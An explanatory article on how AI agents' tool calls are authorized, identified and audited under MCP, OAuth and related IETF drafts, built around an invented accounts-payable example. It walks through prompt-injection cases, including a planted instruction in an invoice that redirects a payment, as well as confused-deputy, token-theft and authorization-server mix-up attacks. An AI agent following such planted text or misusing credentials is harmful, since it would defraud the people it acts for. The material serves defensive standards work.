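# Standards for authorizing and auditing the actions of AI agents

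## What happens when an AI agent calls a tool, and what is there to standardize?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. A tool is an outside program that does something the model cannot do alone, such as searching a mailbox, changing a file or sending money. A tool call is a request to such a program that gives the tool's name and the details it needs (its arguments). Companies and standards bodies are now writing common rules for who may authorize an agent to take which actions, where each call is checked, and what record is kept.

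Without tools, a model can only advise. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model lists steps and the user carries them out, such as opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. This is slow, but it lets a person stop a bad suggestion before it takes effect. An agent with tools carries out most steps without a person, so something else has to decide which tool calls to allow.

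### The path of one call

Take an invented company. An employee tells an accounts agent to pay the week's supplier invoices. The agent reads mail through one program and pays through another, and the company has set a limit of 5,000 euros on each payment. Both programs use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. In MCP the application that the employee uses is the client, and the programs that offer tools are MCP servers. (Strictly, as Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) has it, the application is a "host" that runs a separate client for each server. The difference seldom matters.)

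A payment then goes as follows.

1. The client asks each server what tools it has. The payments server replies with names, plain-language descriptions and a schema, which is a machine-readable account of the arguments each tool takes.
2. The client gives the model the employee's request along with those descriptions.
3. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. It has no line to the bank, or even to the MCP server. All it produces is output that the client reads.
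4. The client sends the call to the payments server with a credential attached, perhaps after asking the employee to confirm.
5. The server checks the credential and the arguments, and passes the order to the bank's own system.
6. The result comes back to the client, which adds it to what the model reads, and the model picks its next step.

The message in step 4 is small. In the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays down, and leaving out some housekeeping fields such as the protocol version, a payment of 1,250 euros might look like this:

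```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "make_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "payee": "Example Supplies",
      "account": "(the supplier's account number)",
      "amount_cents": 125000
    }
  }
}
```

A tool call has no standard field for the agent's reason for making it. The payments server receives a payee, an account and a sum, but not the invoice or the employee's request. The Model Context Protocol is designed so that the full conversation stays with the host and no server can see into another. This protects privacy, because the mail server receives nothing about the company's payments. But it also means that the payments server, which is best placed to refuse a payment, has the least information about why the agent is making it.

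Real deployments have more parties than this. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists users, hosts, several clients and servers, and the databases, internal systems and commercial services behind those servers, often in different organizations. The bank in step 5 deals with the payments server and may never learn that an agent was involved in the order.

### Five jobs that people confuse

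Between the employee's request and the bank there are five separate pieces of work.

| Job | Question | In the accounts office |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticating the caller | Who is calling? | The payments server establishes that the call comes from the accounts agent |
| Authorizing access | What may this caller do here? | The agent may create payments but may not read the payroll |
| Deciding on the single call | May this call go ahead, with these arguments? | 1,250 euros, to this account, today |
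| Getting human approval | Does a responsible person agree? | The employee sees the payee and the sum and clicks "allow" |
| Recording what happened | Can someone else check it later? | An entry holds the call, the authority behind it and the result |

Doing one of these jobs successfully proves little about the next. For example, a server can be certain who is calling and still have no grounds to let that caller pay anyone. Even experienced developers confuse identifying a user with granting access. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) includes a reminder that OAuth, the main standard for granting access, does not authenticate users, because programs commonly use its credentials to look up a user's name and then treat the answer as a sign-in.

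The Model Context Protocol requires some of these jobs and only recommends others. Servers must control access and validate the arguments they receive. Clients "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the arguments beforehand and log the use of tools. In a technical standard, "should" allows exceptions, so a client with no confirmation prompt and no log can still conform if its makers think they have good reason.

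Human approval quickly becomes less effective when agents ask for it too often, even though it looks like the strongest of these safeguards. *Back to the Future* (2026), a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this consent fatigue trains people to click "allow" without reading. Records can also mislead, even when they are accurate. Enterprise Security Tech reports a scenario from government guidance in which compromised agents with excessive permissions approve payments while looking legitimate in the audit logs.

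### How OAuth grants access

MCP relies on OAuth to grant access. OAuth is a family of internet standards that let a user authorize a program to act at another service without giving it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with sharing passwords instead. The program has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs. The owner can revoke that access only by changing the password, which also shuts out every other program that uses it. People now share their personal and work credentials with agents, which the NIST post describes as a common pattern.

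OAuth defines four roles, which Hardt illustrates with a user who wants to print photos stored on a photo-sharing site. The user is the "resource owner", the printing service is the client, and the photo site is the protected service, or "resource server". The fourth role is the authorization server, a system that the photo site trusts. The user signs in there, so the printing service never sees the password. When the user agrees to the request, the authorization server issues the printing service an access token, a credential that the service sends with each request for a photo.

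Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so it is important to limit what each one can do. One limit is a short lifetime. Another is the scope, a label for a class of permitted operations. For example, a token with a scope such as photos:read lets the printing service fetch pictures but not delete them. A third limit is the audience, the one service for which the authorization server issued the token. In *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig describe scope as what access the client wants and audience as where the client will use it. A dishonest photo site could not use a token meant for itself at the user's bank, provided that the bank checks the audience.

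In MCP, the client acts as the OAuth client and the MCP server acts as the protected service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, but requires servers that implement it to reject tokens not issued for them.

Hardt and colleagues explain that an OAuth authorization server evaluates policy (the rules for allowing or refusing a request) only when it creates a token. After that, the protected service need only validate the token. This spares a large system from consulting its rules at every request, and it suits a printing service that does one predictable thing. But an agent with a general scope for payments can use it for any payment until the token expires, unless something else checks the payee and the amount. OAuth also defines no scopes of its own, so a label like payments:create covers whatever the payments service's operators decided it should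 cover.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A model reads the user's request, the tool descriptions and the mail a tool has just fetched as a single sequence of text. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the model will read so that it follows them as if they came from the user. In an example from The Record, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve the applicant for interview.

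The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviews current defences (detecting attacks, training models to rank instructions above data, marking the data) and finds that they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. The centre prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

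A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for a person who lacks that authority. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there.

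According to Hardy, the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own license and its user, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Screening the file names would not have worked, because users sometimes had good reason to write to other directories. Patching the rules made them worse, and Hardy's last written version of the conditions for opening a file needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

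An agent with a payments tool has the same problem as the compiler, but is more exposed in one respect. The compiler ran fixed code and took only a file name from its user, whereas an agent's model composes the whole request from text by several authors, some of them strangers. The NCSC's advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, is to reduce the likelihood and damage of prompt injection without counting on a fix, and to consider keeping language models out of systems where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

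In the accounts office, one of the week's invoices is for 4,200 euros and carries a planted instruction to use a different bank account. The agent reads the invoice through the mail server, as the employee wanted. The agent holds a valid token for the payments server, the token's scope covers payments, and the sum is under the 5,000-euro limit. The employee told the agent to pay the invoices, and suppliers sometimes change banks.

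### Why common rules, and who is writing them

If companies settle these matters privately with each tool supplier, N agents and M tools need up to N × M separate integrations, so 20 agents and 50 tools could need 1,000. That is an upper limit, since no agent uses every tool. If they all follow one protocol, each agent and each tool needs adapting only once, for a total of 70 adaptations. Private arrangements are also hard to audit, because each can have its own sign-in, permission names and log format. An outside auditor would have to learn each arrangement before judging it, and there would be too many to get through.

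OAuth has already standardized something similar on a smaller scale. Several implementers had invented their own ways to tell an authorization server where a client would use its token, and Campbell and colleagues wrote a standard parameter to replace them. This standardized the form of the request and left policy local. Here too, the company still decides whether 5,000 euros is a sensible limit.

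The standards work is spread over several bodies. MCP covers the link between client and server, including how a client obtains and presents a token. It now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The revision of 28 July 2026 was the first under the Agentic AI Foundation, according to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026).

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards, including OAuth. In a draft charter, the IETF (2026) describes OAuth as a delegation protocol, and its participants are working on ways to carry a user's authority through a chain of programs. Much of this work exists only as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that anyone may submit and that have no standing as standards. OAuth 2.1, on which MCP relies, is also still a draft, although an IETF working group has adopted it.

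The OpenID Foundation is a non-profit standards organization best known for OpenID Connect, which adds user sign-in to OAuth. Members of its community group on identity management for AI set out their view of the threats in the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). The foundation has also specified a common interface through which a program can check with a separate policy service whether to allow a request.

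NIST's role is to provide guidance on how to apply such standards. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed building and documenting working examples that use existing standards. The examples would at first cover only agents inside organizations, not outside agents from untrusted sources. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

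Finally, gateway projects build programs that sit between agents and tools and can check, change, block and record each call. The July revision of MCP makes this easier. A call sent over the web now repeats the tool's name in a header, a labelled line ahead of the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server can also mark arguments to be copied into headers. If the payments server marked the amount (in whole cents, since the rules exclude decimals), a gateway could block any payment over 5,000 euros by reading one line.

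## How does the Model Context Protocol authorize access to a tool?

When the accounts agent first needs the payments server, its client has no token, no identifier that the server's operators would recognize, and no information about where to get either. In traditional OAuth, a developer registers the program with the service in advance. In MCP, any client may connect to any server, so the specification of 28 July 2026 has the client find out what it needs when it connects. The specification mostly reuses older mechanisms. Tabata counts six refinements to authorization in the July revision and traces all of them to established OAuth practice.

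### Finding the authorization server

The client starts by sending its request without a token. The payments server refuses with status code 401, the web's standard reply to a missing or invalid credential, and adds a header that shows where to go next. With invented addresses, the refusal might look like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
    resource_metadata="https://pay.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
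    scope="payments:read"
```

The address leads to the server's metadata, a short public file that must list at least one authorization server. If the header has no address, the client looks for the file in a standard place on the server's own site. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, stresses that this means the client doesn't have to guess, and makes it harder for someone to direct it to the wrong authorization server.

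The client then fetches a second file from the authorization server. It holds the addresses for signing in and for collecting tokens, a list of supported features, and the server's issuer identifier, a web address that serves as its name. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to compare that name with the address it used to find the file, and to discard the file if the two differ. The client will therefore reject a file from attacker.example that gives honest.example as its issuer. The client later uses this name to check which server has answered it.

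### How the client gets an identifier

An authorization server needs a way to identify the client, and Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets an order of preference for the options. A client that already has an identifier arranged with the authorization server uses it. Otherwise, the client uses a client ID metadata document if the authorization server supports them, then tries dynamic registration. If none of these works, it asks the user to enter the client's details.

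A client ID metadata document is a file that the client's maker publishes on the web. The file's address is the identifier.

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://localhost:3000/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

The authorization server fetches the file and checks that the identifier inside matches the file's address exactly. It also checks that the file lists the redirect address where the client wants the user's answer sent. If a fraudulent website presents this identifier and calls itself Example Assistant, the server will not send the answer to that site, because the fraudster cannot add the site's address to a file on assistant.example. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* describes this as a change from basing a client's identity on a record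 at the authorization server, as dynamic registration did, to basing it on control of a domain.

The protection is weaker for programs on the user's own computer ("localhost"), because any other program on that machine can present the same public identifier and wait for the answer at the same address. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* acknowledges that metadata documents cannot prevent this by themselves. The authorization server must show the user the host name to which the answer will go, and should add a warning when localhost is the only one. Fetching the metadata document also puts the authorization server at risk, because an attacker could submit an address inside the operator's private network as the identifier and make the server send requests there.

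A metadata document shows who publishes a client, and operators can choose to accept clients only from domains they trust. The document does not distinguish between running copies of Example Assistant or between agents.

With dynamic registration, the client sends its description to the authorization server, which creates an identifier and stores a record. Dissanayaka points out that the server must therefore keep a record for every short-lived client that ever connects. The July revision deprecates this method, so it still works but new software should avoid it.

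Credentials from dynamic registration or an earlier arrangement belong to only one authorization server. The client must store them under that server's issuer identifier and never send them to another. If an attacker alters the payments server's metadata to name a different authorization server, the client will therefore not send its existing secret to that server. A client identifier based on a metadata document contains no secret and can be used with any authorization server.

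### Consent, and the theft of codes

Before opening the user's browser, the client generates a secret, records the issuer it expects to hear from, and settles which server and which scopes to name in its request. It should ask only for the scopes it needs, which the 401 refusal normally lists. The browser then goes to an address like this one (shown on several lines, without the usual character encoding):

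```
https://login.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://assistant.example/client.json
  &redirect_uri=http://localhost:3000/callback
  &scope=payments:read
  &resource=https://pay.example
  &code_challenge=(hash of the client's secret)
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

The employee signs in at login.example, sees which client is requesting access, and agrees. The authorization server then sends the browser back to the client with an authorization code, which the client exchanges for a token in a separate, direct request. This keeps the token out of the browser, where it could leak.

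An attacker may still intercept the code, for example with a malicious program that listens on the employee's computer. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) uses the secret to make a stolen code useless. The client generates the secret, a random string *v* called the verifier, and puts only its hash, SHA-256(*v*), in the address above. When the client redeems the code, it sends *v*, and the authorization server checks that the hash of *v* matches the one it received earlier. Even an attacker who has both the code and the hash can't redeem the code, because computing *v* from the hash is infeasible.

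MCP clients must use PKCE and must stop if the authorization server's metadata does not list support for it. PKCE does not protect against a program on the same computer that impersonates the client and starts its own request, because that program has its own verifier.

### Mix-ups between authorization servers

An MCP client may use dozens of authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the client sends the attacker's server an authorization code issued by a legitimate server.

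Suppose the employee connects a new calendar server that turns out to belong to an attacker, with an authorization server at attacker.example.

1. The client records attacker.example as the expected issuer and opens the browser there.
2. The attacker's server immediately sends the browser on to login.example, with a request for access to payments in Example Assistant's name. The client's identifier is public, so this takes no inside knowledge. The attacker also copies the client's PKCE hash into the request.
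3. The employee sees a genuine consent page from a familiar service and agrees.
4. login.example sends a code to the client.
5. The client still has attacker.example on record, so it takes the code there, along with the PKCE verifier.
6. The attacker redeems both at login.example and receives a token for the payments server.

PKCE fails here because the client itself sends the verifier to the attacker. To prevent this, login.example includes its issuer identifier in a field called `iss` when it sends the code in step 4. The client compares this with its record, finds login.example where it expected attacker.example, and stops before sending the code anywhere. The earlier check on the metadata file is needed because, without it, the attacker could claim login.example as its own issuer identifier and the two names would match.

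The Model Context Protocol sets out what the client must do in each of four cases:

| Does the metadata promise an issuer? | Does the response contain one? | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the record and continues only if they match exactly |
| Yes | No | Rejects the response |
| No | Yes | Compares it with the record, as above |
| No | No | Continues |

In a mix-up attack, the metadata the client has recorded comes from the attacker, who can leave out the promise to send an issuer. The client's protection then depends on whether the honest authorization server sends its issuer. Under the July specification, the server only "should" send it, so a client that follows every rule is still exposed if an honest server omits it. The maintainers expect to make the field mandatory in a future revision.

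### The token, the call and the audience check

If the issuer is correct, the client sends the code and the verifier to the authorization server, and names the payments server again in the `resource` parameter. The authorization server returns an access token. It may also return a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client can use to get new access tokens without asking the employee again. The client then repeats the request that the payments server first refused, this time with the access token in a header, and must include the access token in every later request.

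The payments server checks that the token is valid, has not expired, and names the payments server as its audience. The audience check stops an attacker from using a token from one server at another. Suppose an attacker has broken into the company's real calendar server, which also relies on login.example. The attacker can copy a working token from any client request and present it to the payments server. The token's signature is genuine, it has not expired, and both servers may recognize a scope with a general name such as "write". But the token's audience is the calendar server, so the payments server must refuse it.

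Dissanayaka calls audience confusion the most common exploit in production but gives no figures. The safeguard works only if the client names the server, the authorization server writes that name into the token, and the MCP server checks it. MCP cannot guarantee the second step, because some authorization servers do not support the `resource` parameter. Clients must send the parameter anyway, and an MCP server that receives tokens without an audience must verify in some other way that they were meant for it.

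### Why a server may not pass the token on

To carry out the payment, the payments server has to call the bank. MCP forbids it from forwarding the client's token, though that would be the easiest method. The payments server must instead act as an OAuth client and get a separate token from the bank's authorization server.

Forwarding the client's token to the bank would defeat the audience check, because the token's audience is the payments server. To accept it, the bank would have to accept tokens meant for someone else, and it could not tell the payments server from a thief with a copy. In a longer chain, each server that received the token could reuse it at all the others. A drawback of the ban on forwarding is that the separate token used at the bank may show only that the payments server is calling. Showing that the call is on the employee's behalf requires further OAuth delegation mechanisms.

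A server that uses separate tokens can still be a confused deputy. The Model Context Protocol describes an attack on servers that connect clients to another company's service and always use the same client identifier there. Suppose the employee once agreed to let the payments server use the bank, and the bank's website recorded this in a browser cookie. An attacker uses dynamic registration to register a malicious client with the payments server, giving a redirect address the attacker controls, and sends the employee a link that starts an authorization. When the employee opens it, the payments server forwards the browser to the bank under its usual identifier, and the bank finds the cookie and skips the consent page. The payments server then sends an authorization code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges the code for a token.

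The bank saw only the payments server, which the employee had approved. To prevent this, such a server must get the user's approval for each dynamically registered client before forwarding the user to a third party for authorization.

### Asking for more: the 403 challenge

So far the client has only the scope payments:read, which lets it look up past payments. When the agent tries to make a payment, the server refuses again, this time with code 403, which means that the token is valid but does not cover the operation. Code 401 would mean that the token is missing or invalid.

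```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
    error="insufficient_scope",
    scope="payments:create",
    resource_metadata="https://pay.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
    error_description="Creating a payment needs further permission"
```

The client should respond to the refusal with what the specification calls step-up authorization. It adds payments:create to the scopes it has already requested, goes through the authorization flow again to get a new token, and repeats the call. The server should list every scope the operation needs in one refusal, so that the user doesn't have to go through a series of consent pages. The client should give up after a few attempts. A client acting on its own behalf, with no user to ask, may give up immediately.

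The client requests its old scopes along with the new one because the refusal lists only what this operation needs. A client that requested only payments:create could lose the ability to look up payments. But permissions accumulate as a result, because an agent that once needed an unusual scope keeps requesting it, and the flow has no step for giving a scope up.

A server may choose the required scopes based on the call's arguments. For example, the payments server could require a scope called payments:large for payments over 5,000 euros. Like any scope, it would cover every such payment until the token expired.

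Step-up authorization suits a person who is using an app and understands why it is requesting more access. For agents, Dissanayaka describes it as "human-clicked OAuth stretched over an autonomous caller". The employee in the accounts office sees that the assistant is requesting permission to create payments but not why, because the standard request, like a tool call, has no field for the agent's reason.

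### What the specification leaves open

Authorization is optional in MCP, and web-based servers that control access "should" follow the flow but are not required to. The flow does not cover servers that the client starts as local programs on the user's computer and communicates with through standard input and output ("stdio"). Under the specification, these servers should take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings on the same machine. A credential might be a key for the payments service that a developer pasted into a configuration file. The MCP flow then provides no consent page, scopes or audience check, and the agent can do whatever the key allows.

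The main flow uses bearer tokens, which an attacker may steal from a client's storage or a server's logs. The specification requires secure storage and recommends short token lifetimes.

The flow also does not protect against the invoice with the planted bank account, because no one has stolen or redirected a token and every check passes. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, by the security vendor Tigera, says more broadly that the July changes strengthen how a client authenticates to a server but leave agent identity, decisions on individual requests, delegation and audit outside the specification.

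### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

The standard flow asks each user to approve each server. This suits people connecting their own accounts, but a company with 300 employees and 20 servers could end up with 6,000 separate approvals and no central list of them. The Model Context Protocol team reported, when announcing an alternative, that repeated consent prompts were among the biggest complaints from companies. Security staff could not enforce a common policy because access depended on what each employee had approved. Employees could also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. When someone left, administrators had to revoke access service by service, according to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*. Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* adds consent fatigue to these complaints.

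Enterprise-Managed Authorization is an optional extension to MCP that lets an employer decide whether to authorize access to a tool. An administrator sets the rules in the company's identity provider, the system employees already use to sign in to work applications. Parecki (2025) proposed the idea in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* in June 2025, and the extension became stable a year later.

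It relies on a signed statement from the identity provider called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed statements.) *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), an IETF working group draft, defines the ID-JAG. The draft calls the general pattern Cross App Access, which is not limited to MCP. The exchange works as follows.

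1. The employee signs in to the client through the identity provider, as on any working day. The client receives an ID token, which is a signed statement of who has signed in.
2. The client sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for an ID-JAG. It names the payments server, that server's authorization server and the scopes it wants.
3. The identity provider checks that it issued the ID token to this client, and applies the administrator's rules, which may depend on the employee's role or group. It can refuse, or grant fewer scopes than the client requested.
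4. If the rules allow access, the identity provider signs an ID-JAG and returns it.
5. The client presents the ID-JAG to the payments server's authorization server and authenticates itself there.
6. That authorization server checks the ID-JAG, works out which of its own accounts belongs to the employee, applies its own rules and issues an access token.
7. The client calls the payments server with the token, exactly as in the standard flow.

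The employee sees only the sign-in page. Leaving out its type label, times and serial number, the ID-JAG might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://idp.employer.example",
  "sub": "employee-0194",
  "aud": "https://login.example",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "resource": "https://pay.example",
  "scope": "payments:read payments:create"
}
```

In this ID-JAG, the employer's identity provider (`iss`) certifies to login.example (`aud`) that the employee (`sub`) may use Example Assistant to reach the payments server with the listed scopes. The authorization server must reject an ID-JAG that names an audience other than itself, so the operator of one service cannot reuse an employee's ID-JAG at another. It must also reject an ID-JAG presented by any client other than the one named in it, so someone who stole a copy would also have to authenticate as Example Assistant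 to use it.

That protection works only if the client can prove its identity, so Parecki and colleagues recommend the method only for "confidential" clients, which can keep a secret or private key. The client in the metadata document above has neither, so it would have to add a key to use this method. Other clients should send the user to a consent page as before. WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026), a guide from an identity vendor, advises server operators to expect to support both routes indefinitely.

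### What central control provides, and what it costs

The administrator can now let the accounts staff create payments, keep everyone else out, and change either rule in one place. Revoking access at the identity provider probably does not take effect immediately across all clients, although the extension's documentation says it does. Under the draft, the identity provider can refuse to issue more ID-JAGs, but it does not issue the access tokens or set their lifetime. In the examples from Parecki and colleagues, an ID-JAG lasts five minutes and the resulting access token lasts 24 hours. If the client collected such a token at 9:00 and the administrator removed the employee at 9:05, the token would work until 9:00 the next day, unless the payments server's authorization server cancelled it sooner. These lifetimes are only illustrative, but a company that wants fast revocation needs short-lived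 tokens from every service it connects.

The MCP team also advertises a single audit trail across all connected servers. According to WorkOS, the extension's text limits what the identity provider can see to the issuing of tokens. So the trail would show that the accounts agent gained access to the payments server on Monday morning, but not which payments it made.

WorkOS points out that a consent page, despite its faults, lets employees notice an excessive request and decline it. They lose that chance under the extension, because an administrator has already decided, perhaps months earlier and for a whole department. Whether this makes access safer depends on how carefully people read consent pages, and reports of consent fatigue suggest that many do not read them carefully. A careful administrator may well make better decisions than 300 hurried employees, but a careless administrator's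 mistakes affect all of them.

The company also relies more heavily on its identity provider. If the provider is down, clients cannot get new ID-JAGs. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account could open every connected server to an agent without any consent page appearing. Part of this risk already existed, because the extension works only where the client and the payments server's authorization server already trust the same provider for sign-in. An attacker in control of that provider could already have signed in to both as any employee. The authorization server can still refuse an ID-JAG or narrow its scopes, although it depends on the provider for its information about the employee. The draft does not specify how the authorization server comes to trust a provider and obtain its signing keys, so each service must arrange this itself.

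Okta, where Parecki works, was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic added it to its client Claude, and Microsoft added it to the code editor Visual Studio Code, also a client. Seven server makers, including Atlassian, Figma and Linear, supported it at launch. The Model Context Protocol interest group for the extension notes that it is useful only when a company's identity provider, client and server all work together.

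Keycloak, an open-source identity system, can accept ID-JAGs as of version 26.7, but only as an experimental feature that its developers advise against using in production. The code that would let Keycloak issue ID-JAGs, and so act as the identity provider, was still under review in September 2026.

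## How does a service know which agent is calling?

When the payments server receives the order to send 4,200 euros to the bank account named in the planted instruction, it can identify the client as Example Assistant and the user as a particular employee. That may not identify the agent, because "agent" can mean several things. Suppose two copies of Example Assistant are working for this employee on Monday morning, one paying invoices and the other booking travel. Only the copy paying invoices has read the planted instruction.

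| What the service identifies | Answer for this payment | What the service would stop by blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Example Assistant | Every customer's copies |
| The running copy | The one that began the invoice run at 9:00 | This invoice run |
| The model | The language model that chose the steps | Every agent that uses the same model |
| The operator | The company | All the company's agents |
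| The person | The employee | Both copies, and perhaps the employee's own access |

Client metadata documents identify the product through its publisher, and an ID-JAG adds the employer and the employee. Neither identifies the running instance or the model. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that IETF participants discussed this gap in San Francisco, and admits that people in the field have often been vague about whether an OAuth client identifier means a piece of software or one instance of it. According to Flanagan, a service that wants to settle liability needs different information from one that wants to manage its traffic, and some services may not need to identify the agent at all.

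### The agent as a running program

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft, treats an agent as a workload, an engineering term for a running program. The language model is outside the workload and is one of the services the program calls, so the identity belongs to the program rather than the model. The program must also keep its credentials away from the model, so that a prompt injection cannot make the model disclose them.

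The draft defines no new protocols. Lombardo, in *Assembly Required*, recalls that several IETF groups were each approaching agents from their own direction, although identity specialists had spent the better part of two decades building tools for authentication and delegation. The draft combines those tools. It uses OAuth for authorization, and takes most of its identity layer from two other efforts:

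- SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a framework that companies already use to issue identities to their programs automatically.
- WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is an IETF working group. It is writing a more general identifier format, which SPIFFE's identifiers fit, along with credential formats and ways for a program to prove its identity to another.

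Under the draft, each agent must have exactly one WIMSE identifier. This is an address that begins with a trust domain, meaning the set of systems for which one authority issues identities. For the invoice copy it might be:

```
spiffe://employer.example/finance/accounts-agent/run-0412
```

The company chooses the part of the identifier after the domain. If that part ended at "accounts-agent", all copies of the agent would share one identifier and the payments server could not tell them apart. The identifier must stay the same for the lifetime of the workload's identity, because permissions and logs refer to it. The company has to decide whether that lifetime is one invoice run or all the years it uses the product.

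Any program could claim this identifier, so the issuing system first gathers evidence about the program and the environment it runs in. This step is commonly called attestation, and the July version of the draft covers it under the broader term "posture assessment". The issuing system might ask the company's cloud platform which machine the program is running on, and compare a hash of the program's files with the version that security staff approved. Riskier deployments may require several independent signals, including evidence from secure hardware. But the draft prescribes no particular method, and its list of possible signals includes the operator's own assertions. Credentials in the same format may therefore rest on very different checks, and a credential need not include the evidence behind it.

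It is also difficult to get that evidence to an outside service. At the WIMSE group's July meeting, Tirumaleswar Reddy presented a proposal to send it in two new HTTP headers, because attestation tied to an encrypted connection stops at the first proxy. According to the IETF minutes, someone objected that the evidence must be tied to the session, because failing to do this had led to a known vulnerability. Reddy replied that a one-time number ties the evidence to the request.

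### Credentials and proof of a key

If the program passes the checks, it receives a short-lived credential. In WIMSE this can be a workload identity token, which the trust domain's authority signs and which links the identifier to a public key. Simplified, it might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "spiffe://employer.example/finance/accounts-agent/run-0412",
  "exp": "(Monday, 10:00)",
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(the agent's public key)" }
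}
```

The agent holds the private key that matches its credential. Before the credential expires at 10:00, the agent gets a new one, and the issuing system can repeat its checks. Kasselman and colleagues present short lifetimes as an alternative to revocation, because a stolen credential soon stops working. They advise against static API keys, which are long-lived strings that work for anyone who has a copy and do not identify the holder.

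The payments server also needs evidence that the caller has the private key. One WIMSE method, the workload proof token, works as follows.

1. The agent writes a short statement with the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of its identity token. It signs the statement with its private key.
2. It sends the statement and the identity token along with the request.
3. The server checks the identity token's signature against the trust domain's public key, then reads the agent's identifier and public key from the token.
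4. The server uses the agent's public key to check the signature on the statement. It also checks the recipient, the expiry time and the hash, and that it has not seen the number before.

A thief who copies only the identity token from a log cannot produce the signed statement, but one who copies both could reuse them until the statement expires, unless the server keeps track of the numbers.

WIMSE offers two other methods. In the first, the agent signs parts of the web request, including a digest of its contents, so a proxy can't change the contents without invalidating the signature. The second is mutual TLS, in which both programs present certificates when they open an encrypted connection. Mutual TLS is well established, but if a gateway ends the agent's connection and opens its own, the server authenticates only the gateway. SPIFFE has credentials that work with these methods. It also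 has a bearer format, which doesn't require the caller to prove that it holds a key.

The agent can also use its credential to authenticate to an OAuth authorization server. The resulting access token identifies the agent and the employee in separate fields.

### A shopping list of standards?

In June 2026 the WIMSE group discussed whether to take on the draft. Yaron Sheffer, who is writing WIMSE's specification for signed requests, strongly supported doing so but said the draft felt more like a shopping list of standards, according to the minutes (IETF, *WIMSE Interim*, 2026). Sheffer could not tell whether the WIMSE parts were enough for an agent to call a tool, whether critical steps needed OAuth, or how the two fit together.

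Kasselman agreed that the draft could be more specific, but defended some of the looseness because organizations often run several authorization systems at once and need room to fit in what they already have. Brian Campbell, another author, wrote in the IETF meeting's chat that the draft "sounds like it needs to be more specific". Paul Carleton, speaking from the MCP side, said that companies ask about agent authentication in every conversation, and requested concrete example deployments.

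Sheffer's criticism matters in practice because two companies could both follow the draft and their agents and tools might still be unable to authenticate to each other. One company could use certificates and mutual TLS, while the other uses identity tokens and signed statements. Leaving room for existing systems makes the draft easier to adopt but does not solve this incompatibility.

In July, participants also questioned the premise that agents are workloads. One asked whether a program with only an OAuth client identifier and a secret counts as a workload, and another opposed adoption at that stage because the draft conflated definitions. Karthik Rampalli described a related problem, in which sub-agents use their parent agent's credentials, so every request appears to come from the parent. In the accounts office, the payments server could not distinguish a sub-agent that only reads invoices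 from the agent that pays them.

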